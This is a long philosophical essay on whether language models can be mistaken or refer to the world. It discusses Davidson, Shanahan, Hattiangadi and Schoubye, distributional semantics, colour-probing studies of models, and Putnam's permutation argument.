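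Training changes a language model's weights, but nothing in that step amounts to noticing the change or thinking that an earlier belief was false. Researchers call the prediction loss on a single token its "surprisal", but this is not surprise in Davidson's sense, which requires such a thought.

Still, Davidson only partly supports the sceptic. He held that linguistic communication is enough to show that a creature grasps the difference between what it believes and what is the case, and a chatbot at least seems to communicate. He also declined to say whether "all that prevents computers from being rational is their genesis". But he thought that communication requires both speakers to respond to the same things, and each to take the other, correctly, to share a world with them. A network trained only on text has encountered other people's words but not the objects they describe.

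Davidson also warned that even if attributing beliefs or desires to something usefully explains its behaviour, it may not have them. Someone who had never heard of heat-seeking missiles might sensibly explain a missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson says this explanation would be wrong because the desire belonged to the people who built the missile. The same objection can be made to Dennett's remark that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early.

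### Haugeland on recognising something wrongly

Haugeland started from recognition, which seems to demand less than belief. Suppose burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm. The alarm was wrong if we describe it as responding to fire, but right if we describe it as responding to smoke. Nothing in the alarm makes one description better than the other.

*Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, by Adams and Maher, starts from a passage in which Haugeland argues that recognition must differ from a response of this kind. A response is just whatever it is, to whatever is there, whereas recognition can go wrong. It can go wrong only if there is some definite thing that the recogniser is supposed to pick out, and that thing is definite because it determines whether the recogniser got it right. Haugeland concludes that recognising an object requires the object to serve as a standard that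 the recognition could fail to meet.

The standard for the smoke alarm comes from us, since we bought it to warn us of fires. Haugeland called this kind of aboutness derivative. Just as the image in a photocopy has to come from something that is not a photocopy, derivative aboutness has to come from original intentionality, meaning aboutness that does not come from anything else.

To tell the two apart, Adams and Maher propose that a system is originally subject to a norm if and only if it can modify its own behaviour when it fails to meet the norm. If Nat says that the window should be shut, he is holding the window to a norm, but someone else has to shut it. If he tells himself that he should shut his mouth, he can correct his own behaviour. For original intentionality, the norm is accuracy, so the system must be able to modify its own behaviour when it is inaccurate.

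Adams and Maher are arguing against Tyler Burge, who thinks that perception requires much less. As you walk around a square table, the image on your retina keeps changing shape, but you still see one square table. Burge calls the process responsible a constancy mechanism. He thinks having one is enough to represent things accurately or inaccurately, because it separates the table from the table's effects on your eye. Adams and Maher reply that the retinal image is as real as the table, so separating the two is not the same as telling appearance from reality. They also argue that a constancy mechanism does not hold itself to accuracy.

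For a language model, the result of their test depends on which part of the system we test. A network does not change its own weights in ordinary use, so developers who retrain one that keeps naming Sydney are like the person who shuts the window. But within one conversation, a model can give a wrong answer, receive the output of a failed check, and then give a different answer. The role of the check doesn't rule out that the model corrected itself, since Tom changed his own mind about whales even though the museum guide corrected him.

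The test also looks too easy to pass. A clock that checks itself against a radio signal every night and resets itself if it is slow modifies its own behaviour when it is inaccurate, yet few people would credit it with original intentionality. Nat differs from the clock because he *thinks* that he should shut his mouth. The clock passes the test unless that difference matters. If it does matter, a system must be able to think of its failure as a failure, which brings back Davidson's demand for a concept of error.

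### Peirce on signs that point

Peirce sorted signs by how they relate to their objects, the things they stand for. An icon resembles its object, as a map resembles a country. A symbol stands for its object by convention, as most words do. An index is actually connected to its object, as a pointing finger is to the place it points to. Peirce wrote in 1903 that an icon exhibits a state of things as if it were purely imaginary, whereas the value of an index is that it "assures us of positive fact".

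One can build an argument for answerability on this remark, although it goes a step further than the remark itself:

- A description can fit an imaginary thing as well as a real one.
- Unless an index ties the description to some particular thing, nothing in the world can fail to fit it.
- So a thought that the world can contradict needs an index.

For example, "the capital is on the coast" is not true or false until something settles which country we are talking about.

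This requirement is weaker than Davidson's, since a thought can be connected to Australia even if the thinker has no concept of belief. Language models might also meet it to different degrees. The word "Canberra" in an atlas is connected to the city by a chain of printers and surveyors, and a network trained on the atlas adds one more link. It is doubtful whether such a long and mixed chain still counts as an index. A footprint points to whoever made it, but it is much less clear that a summary of ten thousand people's remarks about footprints points to the people who left them. A system that receives a photograph or a thermometer reading has a much shorter connection to what it represents.

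### Shanahan on bare models and larger systems

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan applied a requirement of this kind to language models in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). In his example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then asks a chatbot called BOT, which gives the same answer.

Shanahan argues that Bob knows where Burundi is and that the language model inside BOT does not. At most, the model knows that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words, and he calls it a category mistake to confuse the two kinds of knowledge. Nobody would confuse knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" with "knowing that twinkle twinkle little", which makes no sense.

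Bob can check what he says against standards outside himself by looking at a map, asking someone who has been there, or debating it with Alice. A bare model, meaning the trained network on its own, has no access to any such standard. Shanahan holds that something counts as a belief about the world we share only if its owner can update beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from that world.

Shanahan distinguishes his argument from Davidson's. Davidson asked whether there can be belief without language, while Shanahan asks when a sentence reflects a belief. He wants to know whether we would still use the word "belief" once we know how the system works, and he doesn't claim to have found a hidden metaphysical fact about belief.

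The nursery rhyme shows that predicting a word differs from knowing a fact, but a system could do both. Shanahan considers the reply that training might produce internal mechanisms that deserve to be called beliefs. He answers that a bare model's mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the words it predicts. That claim is partly empirical, and experiments on whether models distinguish what is true from what people are likely to say are relevant to it. His point that a network given only a question and no tools can't check its answer against the world is easier to defend.

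Shanahan relaxes his verdict as more machinery surrounds the network:

| System | What it can check its words against | Shanahan's view of calling its states beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Nothing | A category mistake |
| Simple chatbot such as BOT | Nothing | The idea makes sense, but the answer is no |
| System that consults Wikipedia and edits the model to match | Text that other people keep accurate | More compelling, with a reminder of how unlike us it is |
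| System that guesses about an image, verifies the guess and retrains | The image, perhaps with human help | Perhaps less problematic |
| Robot directed by a language model | Objects, through its sensors | Depends on how the model is built into the robot |

Shanahan's image system that retrains itself was hypothetical, and he noted that most real ones relied on fixed correlations between pictures and words. If such a system outputs "dog", it may be responding to a kennel, because kennels often appear in pictures of dogs. His example of a robot was SayCan, in which a language model scores possible actions for usefulness, such as fetching a sponge to clean up a spill. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to judge which actions are feasible. The robot handles real sponges, but Shanahan thought its use of language was too limited to compare with ours.

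He revised the paper in February 2023. Assistants that search the web, run code and accept images have since become common. Most of them fall between the rows of the table, because they consult outside sources without updating the network to reflect what they find. They have much better access to evidence than BOT, but experiments are needed to determine whether they respond to that evidence appropriately.

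But Shanahan also thinks that our talk of belief depends on an understanding of one another that tools can't supply. People gain it by learning language in a community, from others with the same evolutionary heritage. He considers its absence important when deciding whether to speak of a system's beliefs. That is reason for caution, but he does not show that a system without our history could never have beliefs, and he says explicitly that he is not claiming this.

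### Whether chatbots bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for what someone says without caring whether it is true, unlike a lie, which is meant to hide the truth. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article in Scientific American, applies the term to ChatGPT. It argues that a chatbot bullshits even when its sentences are true, because it cannot care about truth and aims only to produce humanlike text.

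"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that "bullshit" is a better word than "hallucination", the usual name for a chatbot's falsehoods. When Macbeth sees a dagger in the air, his eyesight, which normally represents the world well, has gone wrong. The paper argues that ChatGPT's falsehoods are not failures of this kind, because the program never tries to represent the world. When a lawyer using ChatGPT in 2023 ended up with citations of cases that did not exist, the program was, on this account, doing what it always does.

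Indifference to the truth seems to be a fault only in someone who has some grasp of what truth is. A salesman who makes up a car's mileage doesn't care whether the figure is right, but he knows what would make it right and could check the dashboard. A parrot that squawks the same figure doesn't care either, but nobody would accuse it of bullshitting. If a chatbot has no grasp of truth, it resembles the parrot, and "bullshit" is as misleading a comparison with human psychology as "hallucination". If it does have some grasp of truth, it has much of what Davidson required of a thinker, so the sceptic can't use the charge of bullshitting to show that there is no thinker to be wrong.

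The writers describe what ChatGPT aims at only "to the extent that ChatGPT intends to do anything", and they allow that treating it as a party to a conversation may be a pretence. They also want to keep the blame for errors on the people who build and use chatbots, and that aim doesn't depend on what the program can grasp. A company that sold answers without caring whether they were true would be bullshitting in Frankfurt's original sense.

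They also write that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. That is fair for pretraining but too strong for models whose post-training rewarded verified answers. Such checks still do not make a model care about truth.

### Whether a sentence can be false without a mistaken thinker

Someone could give up on finding a thinker and still hold that reality refutes a chatbot's sentences, since English already gives them a meaning.

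In Gareth Evans's account of names, a community keeps up a practice of using a name. Some members, whom Evans calls producers, deal with the named thing directly and can add to or correct what the community says about it. Others, called consumers, only draw on the practice. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we refer to him when we use it. A language model could be a consumer of every name it uses. It would then depend on human speakers for its connection to the world, but its sentences containing "Aristotle" would still be about him.

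Ruth Millikan's account of language leads to a similar result without mentioning what speakers have in mind. Words and grammatical forms survive because their effects benefit speakers and hearers alike. The declarative sentence survives partly because it gives hearers true beliefs, so giving them true beliefs is its function, even on occasions when it fails. An ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell out an English sentence has not used English, because the function of the words played no part in producing the trail. A language model's words plausibly do owe their production to how people have used them. (Millikan's related account of internal representations is a separate route to error.)

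Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject the whole approach in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a sentence has a definite meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions. They say language models have no such intentions, so their outputs mean nothing. On this view, the outputs cannot, strictly speaking, be false.

In their leading example, a woman named Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this, so they naturally take her to mean that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention settled which kind of bat she meant, even though all her listeners understood her differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that when a language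 model produces the same sentence, there is no fact about which kind of bat it means.

They discuss a rival view from Mandelkern and Linzen. Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. She has said something false about Peano, because the proof was Gödel's. She can refer to Peano, despite knowing nothing else about him, because she picked up his name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a language model can refer to things in the same way.

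Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Kripke's point that to borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention would have to be very slight, perhaps just a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that a model can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a general intention is often not enough. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and a speaker who uses the name has to mean one of them.

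The intentions they require need not be conscious or sophisticated. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and what she means by "bat" depends on which concept led her to speak. The dispute therefore depends on what happens inside the network, where their case is weaker. They say that "bat" gets the same vector whatever it means, so nothing in the model could distinguish the two meanings. The vector is the same when it enters the network, but attention then updates it, so the activations for "bat" will differ after a sentence about caves and after one about cricket. This difference may or may not amount to having two concepts, and the identical input vectors don't settle the question.

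Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a stronger argument by imagining a community whose language has the grammar of English but completely different meanings, and whose written texts match ours word for word. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. From this they conclude that a model's outputs do not depend causally on whether anyone can understand those outputs in line with the conventions of English.

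This means that the meaning of the outputs can't be found in the weights alone. People who think models inherit meaning can accept this, because they think meaning comes from history. Similarly, if a mint printed one banknote and a forger printed another, only the first is money, even if the two are physically identical.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbots' outputs mean nothing, and they explain why chatbots are still so useful by saying that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. If you ask which mammals can fly and the answer mentions a bat, you take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant. On this account, when a chatbot states the wrong dose of a medicine, only the patient's reading of the sentence is false. This explains how the patient is misled, but so does the simpler claim that the sentence itself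 was false, which fits better with how people ordinarily talk about such errors.

Even if the simpler claim is right, the sceptic's opponents need more than the meaning of the model's words to show that the model itself is wrong about something. An atlas also gets the meanings of its words from English, and its sentences can be false too.

### Responding to norms and owning them

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Tanner Leighton tries to describe what a chatbot has that an atlas lacks, without crediting the chatbot with a mind. Leighton's example is a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris." People use the answer to plan trips. It supports the inference that Paris is in France and rules out Lyon as the capital, and if someone challenges it, the model can adjust what it says next.

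Leighton calls this responsiveness to norms and distinguishes it from owning them. A speaker who owns norms treats her claims as commitments, and others can hold her accountable for them. Leighton thinks that language models respond to norms without owning them, and that responding to them is enough to take part in linguistic practice.

Leighton points out that much ordinary language works without the elaborate intentions some accounts of meaning require. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie has made herself understood. A judge who says "I hereby sentence you" relies on her office, not her private thoughts. These cases count against Paul Grice's account of meaning, on which a speaker intends the audience to recognise her intention. They count less against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because the child's "want" may well come from a concept of the cookie, which is the kind of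 implicit intention they have in mind.

The distinction is useful, but being accountable to other people is not quite the same as being answerable to the world. A chatbot may withdraw an answer whenever a user objects, as Tom might have given in when his friends laughed. If it gives way as readily to false objections as to true ones, the facts don't affect whether it changes its answer. Responsiveness to norms brings a system closer to being answerable to the world only if the system follows the evidence rather than the user.

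Leighton also treats it as widely agreed that language models have no beliefs or intentions. People who think some internal states of trained models can misrepresent things would not accept this as a starting point.

### Infants and animals

If being wrong requires the concept of error, then a baby who reaches for a toy that is no longer there is not wrong about anything, and neither is the dog under the oak. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the requirement.

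Davidson accepted the consequence, writing that a week-old infant is no more a rational creature than a snail, although the infant will probably become one. He answered the complaint that this is biased in favour of humans by saying that he was only describing the concepts we have. He thought we can go on explaining what dogs do by their beliefs and desires, since we often have no better way, but that this pattern of explanation is much richer than the dog's behaviour calls for. He also saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts.

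Davidson was less sure about what happens between infancy and speech. In the introduction to his 2001 collection, he says that we have no vocabulary for describing the early stages of a child's path to thought, and that it is unclear what would satisfy the need for one. This leaves a large gap, because a child acquires the concept of objective truth gradually, and before she has it she already looks for things in the wrong places and then tries somewhere else.

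The hardest case for Davidson is one he discusses himself, invented by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur is a superdog from another planet who hatches on Earth, grows up alone and has no language. One day he heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and finds he can't hammer it into shape. He tries again, paces about, and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss thought Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs.

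Davidson agrees that if Arthur was surprised, then he has beliefs, but says that Weiss's description of the behaviour assumes what it should prove. Even successful learning and adapting do not show that a creature grasps the difference between what it believes and what is true. Davidson could think of no way to come to grasp this difference except through communication, but he admitted that he could not prove this step in his argument.

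Animals can more easily meet Haugeland's requirement as Adams and Maher develop it. They deny that a constancy mechanism has original intentionality by itself, but allow that its states might be accurate or inaccurate as part of a larger system. A whole frog or dog could pass their test if it changes its behaviour when it gets things wrong. This is close to Allen's proposal to look for animals that detect their own mistakes and learn from them. Burge would say that perception requires even less.

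The dog meets these weaker requirements, but they make it harder to exclude every language model. A system that runs a program, reads the error message and writes a better program also changes its behaviour after a mistake, whatever else it lacks. A sceptic who wants to count the dog and exclude the system must find some other difference between them. One candidate is that the dog will go hungry if it keeps barking at the wrong tree. But this adds a requirement that something be at stake for the creature, which neither Davidson's notion of surprise nor Peirce's notion of an index includes.

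## The reply from distributional semantics

Davidson, Haugeland and Peirce asked what a thinker needs besides the right words. Researchers in *distributional semantics* instead study word meaning through the contexts in which words occur, and they have found that patterns of use carry a surprising amount of meaning. Some conclude that the sceptic is wrong to contrast having a probability distribution over text with having concepts, because a system could have both.

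Suppose you find the unfamiliar word "tarn" in a novel. Hikers swim in a tarn, it freezes over in January, and sheep drink at its edge. You would guess correctly, from the surrounding words alone, that a tarn is a small lake. In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) connects this "distributional hypothesis" with the lists of numbers that today's models use to represent words.

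In 1957, J. R. Firth made the related point that a word's meaning constrains which words occur near it, as Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024) put it in *Distributional Semantics*. Firth's idea explains why the patterns of words in a text carry information about meaning, and Harris's suggests that someone who has only those patterns can infer the meaning from them.

### From counts to vectors

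In 1993 Redington, Chater and Finch grouped words by their neighbors, using 2.1 million words of adults' speech to children. For each of the 1,000 most frequent words, they counted how often each of 150 common words appeared in each of the two positions before it and the two after it. This gave every target word a *vector*, a list of 600 numbers (four positions times 150 context words). Words with similar vectors fell into groups such as nouns and verbs.

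In later work, one of the groups consisted of foods and included "playdough". Contreras Kallens and Christiansen point out that small children often eat it, so adults talk about it much as they talk about food. The vector for "playdough" accurately reflects how people talk. It would be mistaken only if it amounted to a claim that playdough is food, and the counts contain no such claim.

Raw counts have a drawback, which is that very common words turn up near everything. Pointwise mutual information corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

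$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose that in 10,000 short stretches of text, or windows, "bridge" occurs in 200, "river" in 100 and both in 20. If the words were unrelated, we would expect both in 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 windows. The actual number is ten times that, so the score is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A score of zero means that the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and each additional bit doubles that frequency.

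A word's scores with many context words make up its vector. Here are three words from the same invented text, where "river" and "oven" each occur in 100 windows and "traffic" in 200:

| Word | With "river" | With "traffic" | With "oven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge (200 windows) | 20 windows, 3.3 bits | 16 windows, 2.0 bits | 2 windows, 0 bits |
| tunnel (100 windows) | 4 windows, 2.0 bits | 16 windows, 3.0 bits | 1 window, 0 bits |
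| cake (100 windows) | 1 window, 0 bits | 2 windows, 0 bits | 16 windows, 4.0 bits |

Researchers usually compare vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

"Bridge" and "tunnel" have a cosine of about 0.90, and "bridge" and "cake" have a cosine of 0. The first pair would score just as high if the two words had never appeared in the same window, because a word's vector records which other words appear near it.

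These methods did well early on. In 1997 a model called Latent Semantic Analysis answered 64.4 per cent of the synonym questions from an English test, about as many as non-native applicants to English-speaking universities. In 2013 word2vec replaced counting with a small neural network that learned its vectors by predicting neighbouring words. Subtracting its vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result close to "queen". But older models were poor at telling words that mean the same, such as "car" and "automobile", from words that are merely associated, such as "car" and "street". Their scores dropped sharply on a test that separated the two relations.

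### One word, many vectors

All these methods gave each word a single vector. A modern language model adjusts a word's vector to the text before it, so "ape" has different vectors in "the ape is eating the banana" and "the fighter went ape mode". To get one vector for a word, researchers have to average its vectors over many sentences or feed the model the word alone.

According to the studies that Contreras Kallens and Christiansen review, these activations separate the senses of an ambiguous word while keeping some overall coherence. This finding counts against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that nothing in a model could distinguish the two meanings of "bat".

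### Meaning as conceptual role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill argue that sceptics rely on the wrong theory of meaning. They were answering Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who in 2020 imagined an octopus that learns to use words correctly by eavesdropping on two people on land. Its skill with the word "coconut" would not help it pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean.

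This argument assumes that a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. But we understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exist, and we can work out that a king of San Francisco would probably live in the Presidio. "Postage stamp" does refer to something, yet the stamps that exist do not determine what the term means. A country could issue stamps that are made of clear glass or too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. We would count all of these as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered.

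On this view, a concept gets its identity from its *conceptual role*, the pattern of inferences and connections it has with other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill borrow Ned Block's example of the equation $f = ma$, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining them. Most people who use the equation could say very little about what any of the three ultimately is.

If concepts are like this, a network can have both concepts and a distribution over text. The distribution describes what the network is likely to output, and conceptual roles describe how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill therefore hold that researchers cannot determine a model's meanings from its architecture, training data or objective, and have to examine the relations among its states.

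Piantadosi and Hill expect those relations to resemble ours because human conceptual roles produced the text. Similarly, physicists could build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them. Packard and colleagues showed in 1980 that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a single series of measurements. These comparisons show that a record that looks poor can contain a lot of information. Piantadosi and Hill say that whether training on text recovers human concepts is an empirical question. They think the answer is a partial yes, because models succeed at tasks that depend on relations between concepts.

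One of their steps needs more evidence. They write that a model has acquired important pieces of the conceptual role of "postage stamp" once it finds it probable that stamps are affixed to letters so that the letters can be delivered. But Wagner and Abend distinguish estimating text from estimating events, and a model might give such a sentence a high probability because people often write it, without drawing any inferences from it. Since a role is partly a pattern of inferences, the evidence has to show the model inferring. For instance, if you tell it that a country now delivers all letters free, it should treat it as less likely that anyone there buys stamps.

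The theory also makes it harder to say what happened to Tom, the boy who called whales fish. If all of a concept's connections are part of it, then Tom's concept of a whale changed when he stopped connecting it with fish, and he and the museum guide had never disagreed about the same thing. Piantadosi and Hill say that, similarly, people enriched a concept that already had some meaning when they discovered that water was H₂O. That seems right, but it requires some connections to change while the concept stays the same, and they do not say which connections can change.

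### Meaning between words and meaning beyond them

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, separates two things that the quarrel about the octopus runs together. *Inferential* meaning concerns relations between pieces of text, such as the fact that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. *Referential* meaning concerns the relation between words and things in the world. He finds five positions in the literature:

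| Position | Inferential meaning | Referential meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Reference through structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches the structure of what its words refer to |
| Reference through a community | Yes | Yes, because training connects the model to people who use the words |
| Reference for chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on feedback from people |

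Søgaard doubts that many people hold the first position. A network is too small to memorise its corpus, so it has to predict text it hasn't stored, and doing that well requires something like the knowledge that cars are vehicles. He places Piantadosi and Hill in the second position. That is a little unfair, since they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and one that better models might acquire.

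Søgaard argues against the last position by imagining a model already so good at dialogue that training on feedback leaves every weight unchanged. The models before and after training are identical, yet on this position only the second refers to anything. If people then shared copies of both online, some copies would understand language and others would not, which he finds absurd. The argument will be less convincing to someone who thinks reference depends on history, because a forged banknote can also be physically identical to a real one. Søgaard prefers a sixth view, in which reference depends on both internal structure and history, with colour words relying more on structure and proper names more on history. This view seems to allow two identical networks to refer to different people by the same name.

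He also distinguishes weak from strong reference. Reference is weak if it connects a model's words with another representation, such as the activations of a network that processes images, and strong if it connects them with the world itself. His evidence is for weak reference. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by lining up the vectors of two languages, without any translated pairs. They have found similar matches between language models and image models.

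Two representations can match and both be wrong, however. A network trained on photographs might put whales next to sharks because they look alike, and a network trained on old sermons might do the same because the preachers called whales fish.

### The distributional paradox

Harnad described the trouble with vectors that lead only to other vectors as a "symbol merry-go-round". Suppose all you know about "cat" is that its closest neighbours are "cats", "dog" and "kitten". If you look up "cats", you find "felines", which leads you back to "cats", and you never learn to recognise a cat.

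Yet models of this kind predict people's judgments of how similar words are and, in some studies, roughly when children learn them. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen call this the *distributional paradox*: models without senses or bodies capture much of what we know about meanings that seem to depend on senses and bodies.

Their tentative explanation is that researchers have confused models of a language with models of a mind. Text records a community's shared habits of using words. Over many generations, those habits have adapted to people who see, touch and move about, so the text reflects sensory experience even though the model has no senses. They say language becomes "partially grounded by proxy". They also follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who held that referring is something people do with words. On this account, a distributional model captures the general directions for using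 a word but is not a speaker who follows them.

This conflicts with much of what Piantadosi and Hill claim. Both pairs accept that models recover much of human semantic structure from text. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a system whose states are related in this way already has part of what makes our concepts meaningful. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen hold that the structure belongs to the shared language, and that researchers should stop treating distributional models as models of cognition. Another correlation with human judgments would fit both accounts. It is more useful to ask how far the structure matches something outside language, and whether a model can use it there.

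### Colours and compass points

Colour suits this question because scientists can measure it independently of words. The CIELAB colour space gives every colour three coordinates, and the distance between two colours corresponds roughly to how different they look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) took the 18 names that English speakers most often gave to 330 colour samples. They ranked pairs of these names by similarity in CIELAB and in each language model's vectors, then scored how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning complete agreement and 0 meaning no relation.

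When the names appeared in matched sentences, the best layer of BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored 0.24. The match disappeared when the team shuffled the colours. In a second test, the team fitted a linear formula to predict a colour's coordinates from the vectors. BERT scored 0.76 after they subtracted what the same kind of formula could explain with shuffled colours.

So text carries information about how colours look, but much simpler methods recovered most of it. A table of mutual-information scores got 0.17 on the first test and about 0.71 on the second, and a successor of word2vec got 0.23 and 0.72. By these figures the large models' advantage was modest, although Abdou and colleagues say that large models encode colour space markedly better than simple ones.

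In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether models could use the structure. They wrote grids of zeros with a single 1 and labelled each with a direction, such as "northeast" for a 1 in the top right corner. After 20 labelled examples, GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, named the direction in a new grid correctly 43 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for a random guess among the eight directions. In a harder test, the examples covered only some directions, such as north and east, and GPT-3 named the others correctly 30 per cent of the time. With colours, given as codes for the amounts of red, green and blue, it scored 23 per cent under a lenient rule that accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". The smaller GPT-2 models mostly failed.

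GPT-3 might have memorised web pages that pair colour names with codes, or grids with directions. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated all the direction labels together, so that "north" might mean east and every other label shifted to match. GPT-3 still got 29 per cent of the missing directions right. When they assigned the labels at random instead, it got 8 per cent right. The model was evidently relying on how the directions relate to one another.

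These models are now very old, and later work has complicated the picture. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) examined five text-only models and one that also takes images, using colour descriptions in up to ten languages. The match with CIELAB was weak, mostly below 0.2 on a scale that runs to 1, and on the two sets of human descriptions it fell by about 80 per cent between its peak and the final layer. In a check with smaller samples, the match in three of the five text-only models was closest at the input vectors, which no layer has yet processed and which are the part of these networks most like word2vec.

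The match also depended on wording. English descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", stayed below 0.1. Agreement between languages, at 0.56 to 0.71 in the input vectors, was much higher than agreement with vision. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models share a geometry of colour language, which reflects how people name colours more than how colours look. This fits Contreras Kallens and Christiansen's explanation well.

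But the information can still be there when the overall shape matches weakly. Using the sixth layer of one model, Mistral 7B, a simple classifier could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy. Loyola and colleagues say that their measure is good for comparing layers but should not be used as an absolute measure of contact with perception. We cannot conclude from their figures that these models know colours less well than BERT did.

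Images may add some of what is missing. In *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with people's judgments of colour similarity. CLIP, a network trained on pictures with their captions, seems to have matched those judgments most closely in fine detail.

### Putnam's permutations

The turned compass also shows that the relations among the eight direction words do not alone settle which way is north. GPT-3 could handle both the true compass and the turned one because the prompt had labelled some directions. There are 40,320 ways to match eight words with eight directions. If neighbouring words must go to neighbouring directions, only 16 remain (eight rotations and their mirror images), and "north" could still match any of the eight directions.

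Decades earlier, Hilary Putnam had made a far more general argument of this kind. As PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains, the simplest version rearranges the objects in the world, so that "cat" might apply to cherries. Let an interpretation $I$ give each name $a$ an object $I(a)$ and each predicate $P$ a set of objects $I(P)$. Now take any rearrangement $h$ that swaps objects around, and define a new interpretation:

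$$I'(a) = h(I(a)), \qquad I'(P) = \{h(x) : x \in I(P)\}$$

The sentence "$a$ is $P$" is true under the new interpretation exactly when it was true under the old one, because

$$h(I(a)) \in I'(P) \iff I(a) \in I(P)$$

For example, let $h$ swap Canberra and Sydney and leave everything else alone. "Canberra" now refers to Sydney, and "is inland" now applies to Sydney instead of Canberra, so "Canberra is inland" is still true. If we adjust all the other words in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value. We therefore can't determine what the words refer to just from knowing which sentences are true.

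The permutation leaves false sentences false, so it does not show that a system could never be wrong. A related argument comes closer to showing this. If all the sentences a system accepts are consistent and the world contains the right number of things, some interpretation makes all of them true. If only the relations among the system's own concepts limit the choice of interpretation, we can always choose that one, and only a fact about how many things exist could refute the system. Max Newman raised much the same objection against Bertrand Russell in 1928.

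Applied to language models, this gives the sceptic's conclusion without mentioning probabilities. A network trained on the imaginary corpus, in which every text swaps the names "Canberra" and "Sydney", calls Sydney the capital. It might have a false belief about Sydney, or a true belief about Canberra under another name. If the swap extends to the harbour, the opera house and the parliament, the network's conceptual roles fit the second reading at least as well. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the same problem with their community whose texts match ours word for word but mean something else, and they deny that conceptual roles alone could give a model's outputs meaning.

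Putnam thought it absurd to conclude that our words refer to nothing in particular, and he used that absurdity to argue against a strong form of realism. The philosopher Jody Azzouni notes that Putnam always began by discussing two kinds of constraint on reference. Theoretical constraints are sentences whose truth we hold fixed, and Azzouni says that they can do little by themselves to constrain reference. Operational constraints tie sentences to what we observe or measure. A model trained only on text has many theoretical constraints, and any operational ones came from the people who wrote the text.

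Søgaard replies that matches between a model and the world are far from trivial. The similarity measure for the model's vectors is fixed in advance, and the relations among them must be interpretable, such as distance in space or being a kind of something. With many words and many relations, very few assignments will fit. Colours illustrate this better than compass points, because the space of colours people can see is lopsided and no quarter turn leaves it looking the same. David Lewis gave a related answer to Putnam, arguing that some assignments are better than others because they match words with natural properties, which make the things that share them really resemble each other. Being a cat, for example, is more natural than the property involving cherries that a swapped assignment would give the word "cat".

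A defender of Putnam might object that this reply probably doesn't show that role alone is enough, because it adds something unstated to the role. Fixing the distance between two vectors doesn't establish that the distance must match how alike colours *look*, rather than some contrived relation that fits just as well.

Lewis's natural properties or the causal history of the words could supply what is missing, but both lie outside the pattern of relations among the model's states.

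Putnam's argument applies to people as well as language models, and nobody infers from it that people are never wrong about whales. If human words refer to things, something beyond their relations to other words must make them refer, and the dispute is then over whether a model has it too. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Søgaard adds that a network has to use the match between its structure and the world, and that its success has to depend on that match, which brings in the idea of a state's function.

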